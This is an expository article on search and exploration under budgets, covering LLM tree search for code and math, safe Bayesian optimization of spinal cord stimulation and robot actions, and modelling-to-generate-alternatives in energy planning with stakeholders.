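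Much of the possible gain may come from reading the options before trying them. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose three edits to a faulty program, then write and test all three revisions. The model repeated this for each revision, building a tree of up to four levels. They then replayed different search methods on the same trees. The table covers 5,001 faulty programs for which the tree contained a fix.

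| Search method | Average revisions up to the first fix | Output tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.54 | 14.96 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.59 | 18.12 |
| Random order | 16.54 | 18.98 |
| Deepest first | 17.01 | 17.18 |
| Shallowest first | 17.14 | 22.42 |

AB-MCTS needed 12% fewer revisions than random order, but it used more output tokens than always working on the deepest program. The trees allowed at most three edits per program, so the comparison tested how well AB-MCTS chooses among branches, not how it performs with unlimited widening.

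Sharony and colleagues propose CodeTriage, a small language model that reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and each proposed edit, then predicts how many more revisions the edit will need to reach a fix. On a separate set of trees, it needed 11.80 revisions with this text and 17.14 with only numbers such as the share of tests passed. AB-MCTS uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish between two programs that pass the same share of tests, even when one has a single local error and the other has several that interact.

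The search method matters less with better models. Sharony and colleagues ran CodeTriage unchanged with eleven other language models. On average, these models fixed 49% of programs at the first revision. After up to 16 revisions, the success rate was 84.8% with CodeTriage and 83.8% with AB-MCTS. The two methods were effectively tied for GLM-5.2, the model with the highest success rates.

### When little budget remains

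A new answer is worth less near the end of a search, because there is no time left to improve it. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, built a tree search that takes this into account. Let ρ be the fraction of the token budget still unspent. The score for adding a new branch at a node is

(average score of the existing branches) + λρ × (variance of their scores),

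where λ is a constant. Early on, disagreement among the existing branches is a reason to add another. As ρ falls to zero, that reason disappears. The search also lowers its bonus for neglected branches and increasingly favors those close to a finished answer.

On the hardest level of the MATH500 mathematics problems, with budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, this method's accuracy averaged 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, 69.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and 79.8% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 42.7%, 66.6% and 76.5% for repeated sampling. Reducing the incentive to widen produced only part of the gain. When Miyamoto and colleagues removed only that feature, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points with Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed with Llama.

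AB-MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in most of these mathematics tests. With Llama, it averaged 32.6%. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that it needs richer feedback and a larger budget than they gave it.

### How much depends on the score

The mathematics scores came from a reward model that rated the quality of the reasoning so far. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, so they did little to separate good partial solutions from excellent ones. Miyamoto and colleagues had no suitable reward model for physics, so they had the language model complete each partial solution five times and used the fraction of correct final answers as the score. The table gives averages over the three budgets for Qwen3-32B.

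| Method | Mathematics, scored by a reward model | Physics, scored from the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| AB-MCTS | 76.2% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary tree search | 75.8% | 32.6% |

Ordinary tree search was no better than repeated sampling when it relied on the reward model, but much better when its scores came from the correct answers. The two tests covered different subjects, so the scores may not explain the whole difference, and this scoring method can't be used on physics problems whose answers are unknown. Still, the result suggests how much tree search could gain from a better evaluator. AB-MCTS gained little even when scored against the correct answers, perhaps because its nodes were complete answers, which could only be right or wrong, while the ordinary search had graded scores for partial solutions.

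The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. It reports gains of 10–40% in such fields over greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by taking the model's most likely next word each time. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, since repeated sampling alone raised Llama's accuracy from 22.4% to 42.7% in the mathematics tests above.

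More search can also make the result worse. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that a search modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero became less accurate with a larger budget, on both school mathematics problems and a number puzzle. Their remedy changes how the search chooses branches, so the scoring may not be the only cause.

Even unit tests, which run a program on known cases, can accept wrong answers. In *ReMCTS* (2026), a tree search with a DeepSeek model accepted an answer for each of the 427 problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but only 71% of those answers passed the hidden tests. On another set, HumanEval, it accepted an answer for each of the 164 problems, and 92% passed.

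Further widening doesn't necessarily help with this. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and another 2% are wrong but pass the visible tests. With enough attempts, the search is almost certain to find an answer that passes. But if it returns the first one it finds, that answer will be wrong two times out of three, however many attempts it was allowed.

The ARC-AGI-2 results show the same difficulty. The 23%, 27.5% and 30% figures count a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 programs was correct, even if the search could not identify which one. The usual contest rule allows only two answers per puzzle. When Sakana AI picked two programs per puzzle, favoring those that handled the examples well and came late in the search, the success rate of the three-model version fell from over 30% to 19.2%, because both picks were wrong on about a dozen puzzles for which the search had found a correct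 program.

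## Spinal cord stimulation: widening only as far as safety can be shown

Trying a bad pattern of electrical stimulation can hurt a patient, while trying a bad program in a tree search only wastes a little computing time. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that chose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient trying to regain their grip. A 32-channel electrode stimulated the patient's spinal cord, and it would allow over four billion patterns even if each channel could only be on or off. Some patterns help, some are painful, and some could set back rehabilitation, but nobody knew in advance which were which.

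As with the untested bridge, the missing evidence is about harm. Safe exploration means gathering that evidence without trying an unsafe option. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish safety constraints from ordinary feasibility constraints. An option that breaks a feasibility constraint is useless, while testing one that breaks a safety constraint can destroy equipment or kill someone. Some problems allow a limited number of failures, for example when a failure only crashes a simulation. The method used for the patient is meant for problems that allow none.

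### How StageOpt extends the safe set

Sui and colleagues' StageOpt algorithm starts from a few settings already known to be safe. It also needs a safety function (a measurable score, such as a comfort rating) and a threshold h that the score must not fall below. Open-ended search, which looks for novelty, has no safety function. The safe set contains the settings currently known, with a stated level of confidence, to score at least h.

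The algorithm uses two assumptions to judge settings it hasn't tested. The first is that similar settings have similar scores. A Gaussian process, a statistical model built on this assumption, uses the tests so far to give every setting x an estimated score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The algorithm then gives each setting a confidence interval of

μ(x) ± βσ(x),

where a larger β means more caution. The second assumption is a limit on how fast safety can change. If two settings are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most L × d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

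l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where l(x) is the lower end of the interval for x. In other words, x′ must be safe even if x is as bad as the tests allow and safety falls as fast as it can between the two.

Suppose a device can stimulate any one of 13 positions along the spine, numbered 0 to 12. The patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, and a rating below 4 counts as unsafe. Comfort changes by at most 1 point between neighboring positions. At the start, the clinic knows only that position 2 is safe.

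| Position tested | Comfort | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 ± 0.3 | 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 6.4 ± 0.3 | 0 to 7 |
| 7 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 0 to 7 |
| 7, several more times | 4.8 ± 0.1 | 0 to 7 |

After the first test, comfort at position 2 is at least 7.7, so it must be at least 4.7 at position 5, three steps away. It could be as low as 3.7 at position 6, so the algorithm can't test there yet. A test at position 5 then adds positions 6 and 7 to the ones it can try.

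In the first stage, StageOpt looks for safe settings that would prove another setting safe if their true score were at the top of its interval. It tests the one with the widest interval. After one test at position 7, comfort there could be as high as 5.1, which would make position 8 safe, so position 7 is worth testing again. The repeat tests lower the upper limit to 4.9. Even if comfort at position 7 were that high, comfort at position 8 could be as low as 3.9, which is too low to count as safe, and the first stage ends.

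The second stage looks for the most effective setting inside the safe set. Sui and colleagues used a standard rule that picks the setting with the highest plausible benefit. If the expected grip strength is 10 ± 1 kg at position 4 and 9 ± 3 kg at position 6, the algorithm tries position 6 next, because grip strength could be as high as 12 kg there, compared with 11 kg at position 4. If the grip turns out to be weak, the clinic has used up one test but hasn't hurt the patient, because position 6 is in the safe set.

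An earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, mixes the two stages. At each step it picks the most uncertain setting from two groups, those that might extend the safe set and those that might be the best. Comparing uncertainties this way makes little sense when safety and benefit have different units, such as temperature and gripping force. SafeOpt originally avoided the problem by using performance as the measure of safety. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) extended it to several separate safety limits in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

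The user of StageOpt chooses an acceptable failure probability, such as 5%. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, the chance that even one test in the whole run is unsafe is no higher than that.

### Ten weeks with one patient

Over 10 weeks, the trial ran 564 tests, each of one stimulation pattern. StageOpt chose only which electrodes to use, and the researchers searched exhaustively within a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm learned how well the patterns worked from comparisons between each pattern and the one before it, since people often find it easier to compare two experiences than to score each one. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a similar approach elsewhere in the field, where there is no standard measure of success and patients compare settings as if "trying on glasses".

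StageOpt sampled no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 tests. After about 400 tests, its patterns clearly did better than the physicians' best choice. Sui and colleagues based this comparison on a smoothed curve through the results, which is less vulnerable to the optimizer's curse than picking the single best score.

The 564 tests were not independent, because the algorithm deliberately stayed close to patterns it had already classified as safe. If they had been independent, finding no unsafe patterns would still be compatible with a rate of up to about one in 190, at 95% confidence. The trial gives much weaker evidence about other patients because it included only one. If half of all patients would have experienced an unsafe pattern, a one-patient trial would still have found none half the time. *Failure modes and mitigations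 for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* notes that sensitivity to treatment settings varies from person to person, and that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure.

The improvement in grip is also hard to interpret. There was no second patient for comparison, and ten weeks of practice may have raised the patient's later scores whatever the algorithm chose. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response stays the same, which Sui and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The trial is good evidence that a clinic can use the method on a person for hundreds of tests, but weaker evidence that it beats an experienced physician.

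### Testing only what the optimizer proposes

The physicians considered the safe region complete after between 53% and 71% of the tests. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) argue in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that mapping the whole safe set wastes tests. If the best position is clearly between 2 and 4, there is no need to know exactly where the pain begins near position 8.

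Their algorithm, GoOSE, is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that doesn't account for safety. GoOSE keeps two sets of settings. The pessimistic safe set, as in StageOpt, contains the settings that are safe even if every score is at the bottom of its interval. The optimistic safe set contains those that could still turn out to be safe if the scores are at the top of their intervals, with a small allowance for measurement error.

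The optimizer proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If that setting is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows the test. Otherwise, GoOSE tests safe settings that could provide evidence about the proposed one until the proposed setting either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the optimizer proposes another.

In the example, suppose the optimizer proposes position 8 after the first test at position 7. Position 8 is in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one, so GoOSE tests position 7 again. Once comfort there is known to be at most 4.9, position 8 and everything beyond it drop out of the optimistic set. If the optimizer had proposed position 3, GoOSE would have allowed the test immediately, without another test at the edge.

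GoOSE has the same kind of safety guarantee as StageOpt, and in the worst case it explores just as much. Its measured savings come mainly from simulated route-finding, where an agent must reach a goal without crossing unsafe ground. Over 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than SMDP, an earlier safe-exploration method that can't take a goal into account. Turchetta and colleagues also tested the methods on elevation maps from 16 locations on Mars, where a rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 25°. GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% of the samples SMDP needed. Another goal-directed method, SEO, needed 38% and had much lower travel costs, but it took about 14 times as much computing time per step as GoOSE and couldn't guarantee finding a path.

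Turchetta and colleagues also compared GoOSE with StageOpt and SafeOpt on randomly generated functions, and GoOSE approached the best safe setting faster. But in these tests the same function measured both safety and benefit, so the best setting was also the safest one and the edge of the safe set mattered little. If stronger stimulation works better but also hurts more, the best setting may be at the edge, and GoOSE's speed advantage would probably be smaller. A full map of the safe set can also be useful later, for example if the patient wants to work on a different movement.

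### Where the guarantee can fail

All these algorithms need to start from a setting known to be safe. Clinics often have one, because physicians have already studied some treatments well. For an entirely new device, there may be no setting that is known to be safe.

The algorithms also can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose positions 8 and 9 hurt, but positions 10 to 12 are comfortable and position 11 gives the strongest grip. StageOpt will never try position 11, because every chain of inferences from position 2 has to pass through the painful positions. Even if position 8 were comfortable, the algorithm would have no safe way to find out. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore define the goal as the best setting within the largest region that the algorithm can reach from its safe start. The safe region that the physicians considered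 complete can only have been a reachable region of this kind.

A wrong value of L can make the algorithm either dangerous or useless. Suppose comfort can really change by 3 points per position, but the clinic assumes 1. After the first test, the algorithm will classify position 5 as safe, although comfort there could be zero. If the clinic instead assumes 4, comfort could be as low as 3.7 even at position 3, so the algorithm never leaves position 2.

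Because L is so hard to set, many versions of these algorithms omit it and accept any setting whose own confidence interval lies above the threshold. Sui and colleagues suggest this for practical use, and Turchetta and colleagues did it in their experiments. Bottero and colleagues also omit L, and test the safe setting that should reveal the most about whether some setting outside the safe set is safe. Without L, safety depends entirely on the confidence intervals, and therefore on β.

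The correct β depends on the safety function's RKHS norm, a measure of how irregular the function is. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers have no reliable way to find an upper bound for this norm. They also report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced the correct β with a rule-of-thumb value, usually 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the safety guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues, for instance, used 3.

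Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with β set to 2. They ran it 10,000 times on one smooth artificial function, each time from a random safe start and with a slightly conservative value of L. In 2,862 runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting. That result is for a single function, and the risk varies widely between functions. In a related test with 100 functions, the true function fell partly outside the confidence interval in 27% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The rule of thumb works well for some functions, but a user can't tell in advance whether theirs is one of them.

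Their remedy, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a known maximum measurement error. If the patient's rating is 8 and can be wrong by at most 0.3, comfort is at least 7.7, whatever the statistical model predicts. The model only helps choose which safe setting to test next. LoSBO still requires a trustworthy L, and the clinic can't simply estimate it from tests, because those tests would already have to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations, which may work for a machine but is harder for pain. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates a deliberately high value of the RKHS norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

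Even with the right values, the guarantee covers only the harms that the safety function measures, so a comfortable pattern could still damage tissue. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) stress-tested neural networks that turn camera images into stimulation for artificial vision. Developers had trained the networks to produce accurate images, without explicit safety limits. The researchers altered the input images and found many stimulation patterns that exceeded established safety limits, such as those on the charge at each electrode and the total current. Devices often have built-in safeguards that block or reduce such stimulation. A device can enforce these limits without exploration because they are known in advance, but they do not protect against a harm that nobody has identified.

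A setting's safety can also change over time, but StageOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, because new tests can only narrow a confidence interval. If the patient becomes more sensitive in week eight, the algorithm will still treat settings that passed in week two as safe.

### Opening a robot's action space in stages

Robots raise the same problem, because a robot that learns by trying random movements can damage itself or its surroundings. *SPAARS* (Swaminathan and Hazra, 2026) first restricts the robot to actions like those in recorded demonstrations. A neural network learns to compress the demonstrated actions into short codes and to turn codes back into actions. The robot then learns by choosing codes, so its actions resemble the demonstrated ones. But the compression loses detail, which limits how precise the robot can be.

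A second controller, which can use any action, meanwhile learns to imitate the first. The executed action is

(1 − α) × (restricted action) + α × (unrestricted action),

where α is 0 at first and later rises to 1. It starts to rise when the robot has almost stopped finding new situations and the second controller imitates the first accurately enough. In another version, the robot switches to the unrestricted controller only in situations where its estimated value is clearly higher and several estimates roughly agree.

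StageOpt adds a setting when test results imply that it is safe. SPAARS opens the full action space when there is little left to learn from the restricted one or when another action looks more valuable, and neither condition is evidence of safety. Swaminathan and Hazra claim safety only for the restricted stage, and only if the demonstrations were safe.

Swaminathan and Hazra tested SPAARS only in simulation and measured task scores, not damage. On a hopping robot, the score started at about 55, dipped as control passed to the second controller, and ended at 92.7. A method that learned only from the recordings scored 66.3, but SPAARS also had 300,000 steps of practice, so the staging may explain only part of the difference. On a set of kitchen tasks, a version of SPAARS reached a leading method's final score about five times faster. They attribute that speed entirely to starting with a pretrained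 controller.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a set of permitted actions that learning can't enlarge. At each step, the system generates up to 16 candidate movements, and a learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A separate program with no learned parts then rejects any candidate that fails any of eight checks. For example, the movement must not cross an obstacle on the robot's map, and the robot must still be able to brake safely afterwards. If no candidate passes, the robot stops and then, if necessary, backs up, looks for new candidates or calls a human operator.

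Zhong and colleagues ran each configuration for 600 episodes in a simulator.

| Configuration | Task success | Collisions | Robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Checks only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Random choice among candidates that pass the checks | 31% | 7% | 22% |

The checks account for most of the reduction in collisions, but on their own they left the robot stuck more often. Adding the learned ranking to the checks raised success by 7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The full system's 3-point advantage over the ranking alone could be chance, as could the difference between collision rates of 3% and 4%.

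Collisions still happened even though every executed action in three of these configurations had passed the checks. The checks rely on a description of the robot and a map of its surroundings, either of which can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues give the examples of a transparent obstacle that the sensor misses, a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

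## Energy planning: showing people many near-optimal plans

A cutting-stock solver adds a pattern only if the pattern's reduced cost shows that it can save material. Energy planners, however, sometimes want a plan that their model scores slightly below the best one, because the model leaves out some of what people care about. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that models of public projects omit important considerations, so the plan with the best score can be a poor one. Planners had often used these models to find "the answer", but Brill wanted them to use the models to generate alternatives, which people would then evaluate and develop further.

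Suppose a town needs 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year. Wind power costs €60,000 per GWh and solar power €63,000, and each wind turbine produces 10 GWh a year. If we ignore calm nights, when neither source produces power, the cheapest plan is ten turbines, at €6 million a year. But four of them would have to stand on a ridge that residents want to keep clear. Six turbines and 40 GWh of solar power would spare the ridge for €6.12 million, only 2% more, but a model that minimizes cost will never produce this plan.

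Adding a second objective doesn't always help. A multi-objective model discards any plan that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest. The remaining plans form the noninferior frontier, and the discarded ones form the inferior region. Brill pointed out that the best plan may lie in the inferior region if the model still omits something. Suppose the town's model counts both cost and emissions. Solar panels usually cause more lifetime emissions than wind turbines that produce the same amount of electricity, so the plan with six turbines is worse than the plan with ten on both counts, and the model discards it.

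If the planners knew about the ridge, they could forbid turbines there. But people often discover what they object to only when they see a plan, and some concerns, such as whether a community will accept a project, are hard to put into a formula.

### Searching within a cost margin

Modelling to generate alternatives, or MGA, looks for such plans in two steps. The first step finds the cheapest plan:

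minimize f(x), for x in X.

Here x lists the decisions, such as how much of each technology to use. X is the set of plans that meet demand and respect the technical limits, and f(x) is the cost. If the lowest possible cost is f*, the second step is to

minimize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, for x in X with f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*.

Cost is now a limit instead of the objective. The margin ε is the extra cost the planner will allow, and any feasible plan within it is a near-optimal alternative. The weights, w₁ to wₙ, set the direction of the search. A weight of 1 on one technology and 0 on the others gives the plan that uses the least of that technology, and a weight of −1 gives the plan that uses the most. Planners repeat the second step with many sets of weights to collect a varied set of plans.

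For the town, let x₁ be wind power and x₂ solar power, both in GWh, with costs in thousands of euros. The first problem is to minimize 60x₁ + 63x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 100. The solution is all wind, at a cost of 6,000. The second problem is to find the plan with the least wind that costs at most 2% more, which means minimizing x₁ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 100 and 60x₁ + 63x₂ ≤ 6,120. Since x₁ = 100 − x₂, the cost limit becomes 6,000 + 3x₂ ≤ 6,120, so solar can supply up to 40 GWh.

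| Cost margin | Most the town may spend | Most solar power | Fewest turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €6.00 million | 0 GWh | 10 |
| 1% | €6.06 million | 20 GWh | 8 |
| 2% | €6.12 million | 40 GWh | 6 |
| 5% | €6.30 million | 100 GWh | 0 |

A small margin allows very different plans here because the two technologies cost almost the same. In real energy systems, too, very different plans often cost nearly the same. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compared six studies of energy systems in Europe and the western United States. With a budget 2% above the cost of the cheapest plan, wind capacity could change by as much as 47% of that plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by as much as 68%.

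*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately extreme example with two variables. The optimal plan scores 100 on the main objective but 1 on a second concern that the model omits. Another plan scores 99 on the main objective and 100 on the second concern.

A flat optimum also means a small forecasting error can change which plan is cheapest. If solar power turned out 6% cheaper than the town expected, the cheapest plan would be all solar. Lombardi and colleagues therefore recommend checking any claim that a technology is indispensable by using the model to find a plan that uses as little of it as possible within the margin. The check has to cover combinations too, since a country might be able to give up onshore wind or offshore wind, but not both.

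Planners usually set the margin between 2% and 20%. The evidence for this range is thin and comes from the history of Britain's energy system and a few pilot studies with people affected by energy plans.

### Checking how much the search has missed

The earliest method for choosing weights, called hop-skip-jump, penalizes whatever the previous plans used, which pushes each new plan away from them. Other methods choose the weights at random, or minimize and maximize the use of each technology in turn. Most stop after a set number of runs, so a planner can't tell what types of plan are still missing.

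*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) presents a method for measuring the gap in convex models, where any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. In the town, for example, the plans with ten and six turbines each cost at most 2% more than the minimum, so a plan with eight turbines must also fall within that limit.

ORACLE tracks two regions. The inner region contains the near-optimal plans found so far and all their mixtures, which are necessarily near-optimal too. The outer region contains everything not yet ruled out. At each step, ORACLE takes the point in the outer region furthest from the inner one and uses the energy model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point. Adding this plan enlarges the inner region. If the point was not near-optimal, ORACLE also trims the outer region to exclude it. The true set of near-optimal plans always contains the inner region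 and lies within the outer one, so the largest distance between the two regions is the map's maximum possible error.

Turan and colleagues tested this on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, exploring the capacity of six types of power plant. ORACLE mapped the near-optimal plans to within 1 gigawatt (GW) in 30 runs and 0.1 GW in 144. None of five standard methods got to within 1 GW in 200 runs, and the best three got only to within about 4.5 GW.

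Part of this difference is in what the methods can prove rather than what they find, since the plans from the best three standard methods, together with all their mixtures, filled about the same volume as ORACLE's. A planner who read only the listed plans could still wrongly conclude that a moderate mix of solar, wind and gas power wasn't viable. One near-optimal design had such a mix, but the closest plan on one method's list had a lot of wind and no solar. Mixing the listed plans would probably have produced something close to the near-optimal design. Hop-skip-jump did much worse. Its list suggested that a lot of wind power ruled out gas and solar, when a plan could combine all three.

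ORACLE's guarantee covers only the decisions it explores and doesn't apply to models with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a particular power line. ORACLE also can't find options missing from the model, just as the cutting-stock solver couldn't find the option of buying longer rods.

### What residents of Longyearbyen chose

In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) computed 56,050 designs for the energy system of Longyearbyen, the main settlement on the Norwegian Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. They built an interactive tool in which 126 residents chose among the designs by setting the mix of technologies with sliders. The sliders allowed only feasible designs, so nobody could choose a system that would leave the town without enough energy.

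The residents consistently chose designs other than the cheapest one. This supports Brill's argument, since a model that returned only the cheapest design would have left out the ones they wanted. But the designs they chose cost an average of 81% more than the cheapest (median 91%). When asked how much extra cost was acceptable, the same residents said an average of 26% (median 15%).

The gap could have several causes. Residents who expect subsidies to pay for part of the system have less reason to avoid an expensive design. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, may have affected the answers. People may also have cared more about the technologies than about the cost, especially as they weren't signing a contract. Or they may have given a low figure in the abstract and then found that a higher price bought something they valued. A planner should distrust the choices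 in the first three cases and the stated limit in the last. Showing each resident the two figures side by side and asking them to revise one would help tell these cases apart.

The choice of margin matters here too. With a margin of 20%, the tool could not have shown most of the designs that people picked. Residents would have picked much cheaper designs, and the researchers would not have discovered the conflict. But offering designs at nearly twice the minimum cost may have made them look reasonable.

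Residents wanted some options that none of the 56,050 designs included, namely coal, nuclear power and lower energy demand. Vågerö and colleagues also did not compare the tool with a shorter list of designs, so it is unclear whether a dozen well-chosen ones would have served the residents equally well.

### Stating objectives before creating options

MGA produces plans that differ in their technologies, but these differences may not be the ones people care about. Two plans with very different mixes of heat pumps could look the same to someone worried about truck traffic.

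In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends value-focused thinking, in which people first state their objectives and then create options that would meet them. In the usual approach, which Keeney calls alternative-focused thinking, people identify some options and only then consider how to judge them. For example, people who develop air pollution standards have usually focused on the concentration of each pollutant. Asking those affected what they value would bring up health, visibility and jobs. A planner who starts from health can consider moving a busy road away from a school, which would never appear on a list of concentration limits.

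People do seem to need help thinking of alternatives. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people named fewer than half of their own alternatives when the full set was not obvious, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they named.

Suppose someone has ten options and thinks of five. If the quality of the other five varies in the same way, the best of the ten is as likely to be among the five they missed as among the five they thought of. If quality is normally distributed, even someone who always picks the best of their five will do about 0.38 standard deviations worse, on average, than if they had picked the best of all ten.

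In the other four studies, Siebert and Keeney used people's objectives as prompts, which increased the number and quality of the alternatives. Someone choosing a job, for instance, might think of new options by considering in turn how to earn more, learn more and live closer to family.

But people also overlook their own objectives. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that this happens because people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think hard enough within that range. Giving people the names of categories helped them list more objectives without lowering the quality. So did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

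### Ranking 691 plans for a university campus

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, combined Keeney's approach with MGA. They applied it to Ruhr University Bochum, which uses as much energy each year as about 12,000 German households and needs a carbon-free supply by 2045.

The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and representatives of energy companies and a climate group, about what they wanted from the new system. They used the answers to draw up 11 measures, including running costs, investment costs, exposure to changes in energy prices, land use, the space needed on campus and the number of truck deliveries.

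They then used the measures to direct the search. For most measures, they identified one group of technologies that raises the measure and another that keeps it low. Wood-pellet boilers and plants that burn biological waste, for instance, need truck deliveries. They searched for plans that used as much or as little of each group as possible, with margins of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They also ran a standard search that varied one technology at a time. Together with the cheapest plan, the searches produced 691 alternatives, including some duplicates.

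Searching by objective produced a wider range of results than the standard search on four of the measures and almost the same range on most others. But some of the variety was useless, because the solver sometimes added equipment that never ran when it maximized a group's capacity with a margin above 5%. Such plans still count as alternatives because the second MGA problem requires only that a plan differ from the cheapest one.

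In a second round of interviews, 11 stakeholders (one of them a pair who answered together) said how much weight each measure should have. The researchers converted a plan's result on each measure j into a value vⱼ between 0 and 1, and combined these into a score for each stakeholder:

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + w₁₁v₁₁^γ)^(1/γ).

The weights w are now the stakeholder's own and add to 1. If γ is 1, the score is an ordinary weighted average, so a very good result on one measure can make up for a very bad one on another. Most stakeholders rejected this, so the researchers set γ to 0.2. With two equally weighted measures, a plan with values of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, but a plan with 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.34.

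Most stakeholders considered economic performance the most important broad objective. Even so, the cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th for each of them. It was in the top 10% for only three, and no plan was in the top 10% for everyone.

The ranking was still useful for finding agreement. Across all 691 plans, grid electricity was the only indispensable technology. But every stakeholder's top plans used the deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity, and used heat pumps for more than half of the cooling. Stakeholders disagreed mainly about other ways of heating, with some preferring electricity and others preferring wood pellets or biogas. These divisions did not follow institutional lines, so a negotiation between groups such as students and management might have missed them.

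The researchers used a formula to infer the stakeholders' rankings from their stated preferences, so the stakeholders did not pick any plans themselves. In Longyearbyen, what people said they would pay did not predict their choices well. The same may be true in Bochum, and a simple test would be to ask the stakeholders to compare a few high-ranked plans with the cheapest one. Several stakeholders considered reliability important, but the score did not include it because the model did not represent it. Stakeholders also suggested heat storage and waste heat from a nearby sewage plant, but the researchers lacked the data to include them.

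### Whether so many plans overwhelm people

One objection is that nobody can compare hundreds of plans. Bergup and colleagues report that stakeholders in an earlier MGA study found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Psychologists have studied the general problem as choice overload, the idea that more options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice.

In the best-known experiment, a grocery store offered shoppers a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, recount that 30% of the shoppers who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. But a similar experiment in a German supermarket found no such effect. Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied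 widely, and in some experiments more choice made people more satisfied.

An average near zero could mean that choice overload is rare, or that it is common in some situations and reversed in others. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found evidence for the second explanation in 99 results from earlier research. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to choose with little effort. The overall effect was significant once the analysis accounted for these conditions.

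Energy plans meet at least the first three conditions for most residents. The plans differ in many ways at once, they involve unfamiliar technologies, and few people have a settled view on how much land they would give up for stable prices. So the average effect of zero across jams, chocolates and pens provides little reassurance about showing residents many plans. Scheibehenne and colleagues also cite experiments in which people with clear prior preferences did better with larger selections. This is another reason to ask people about their objectives before showing them any plans, although none of those experiments involved public planning.

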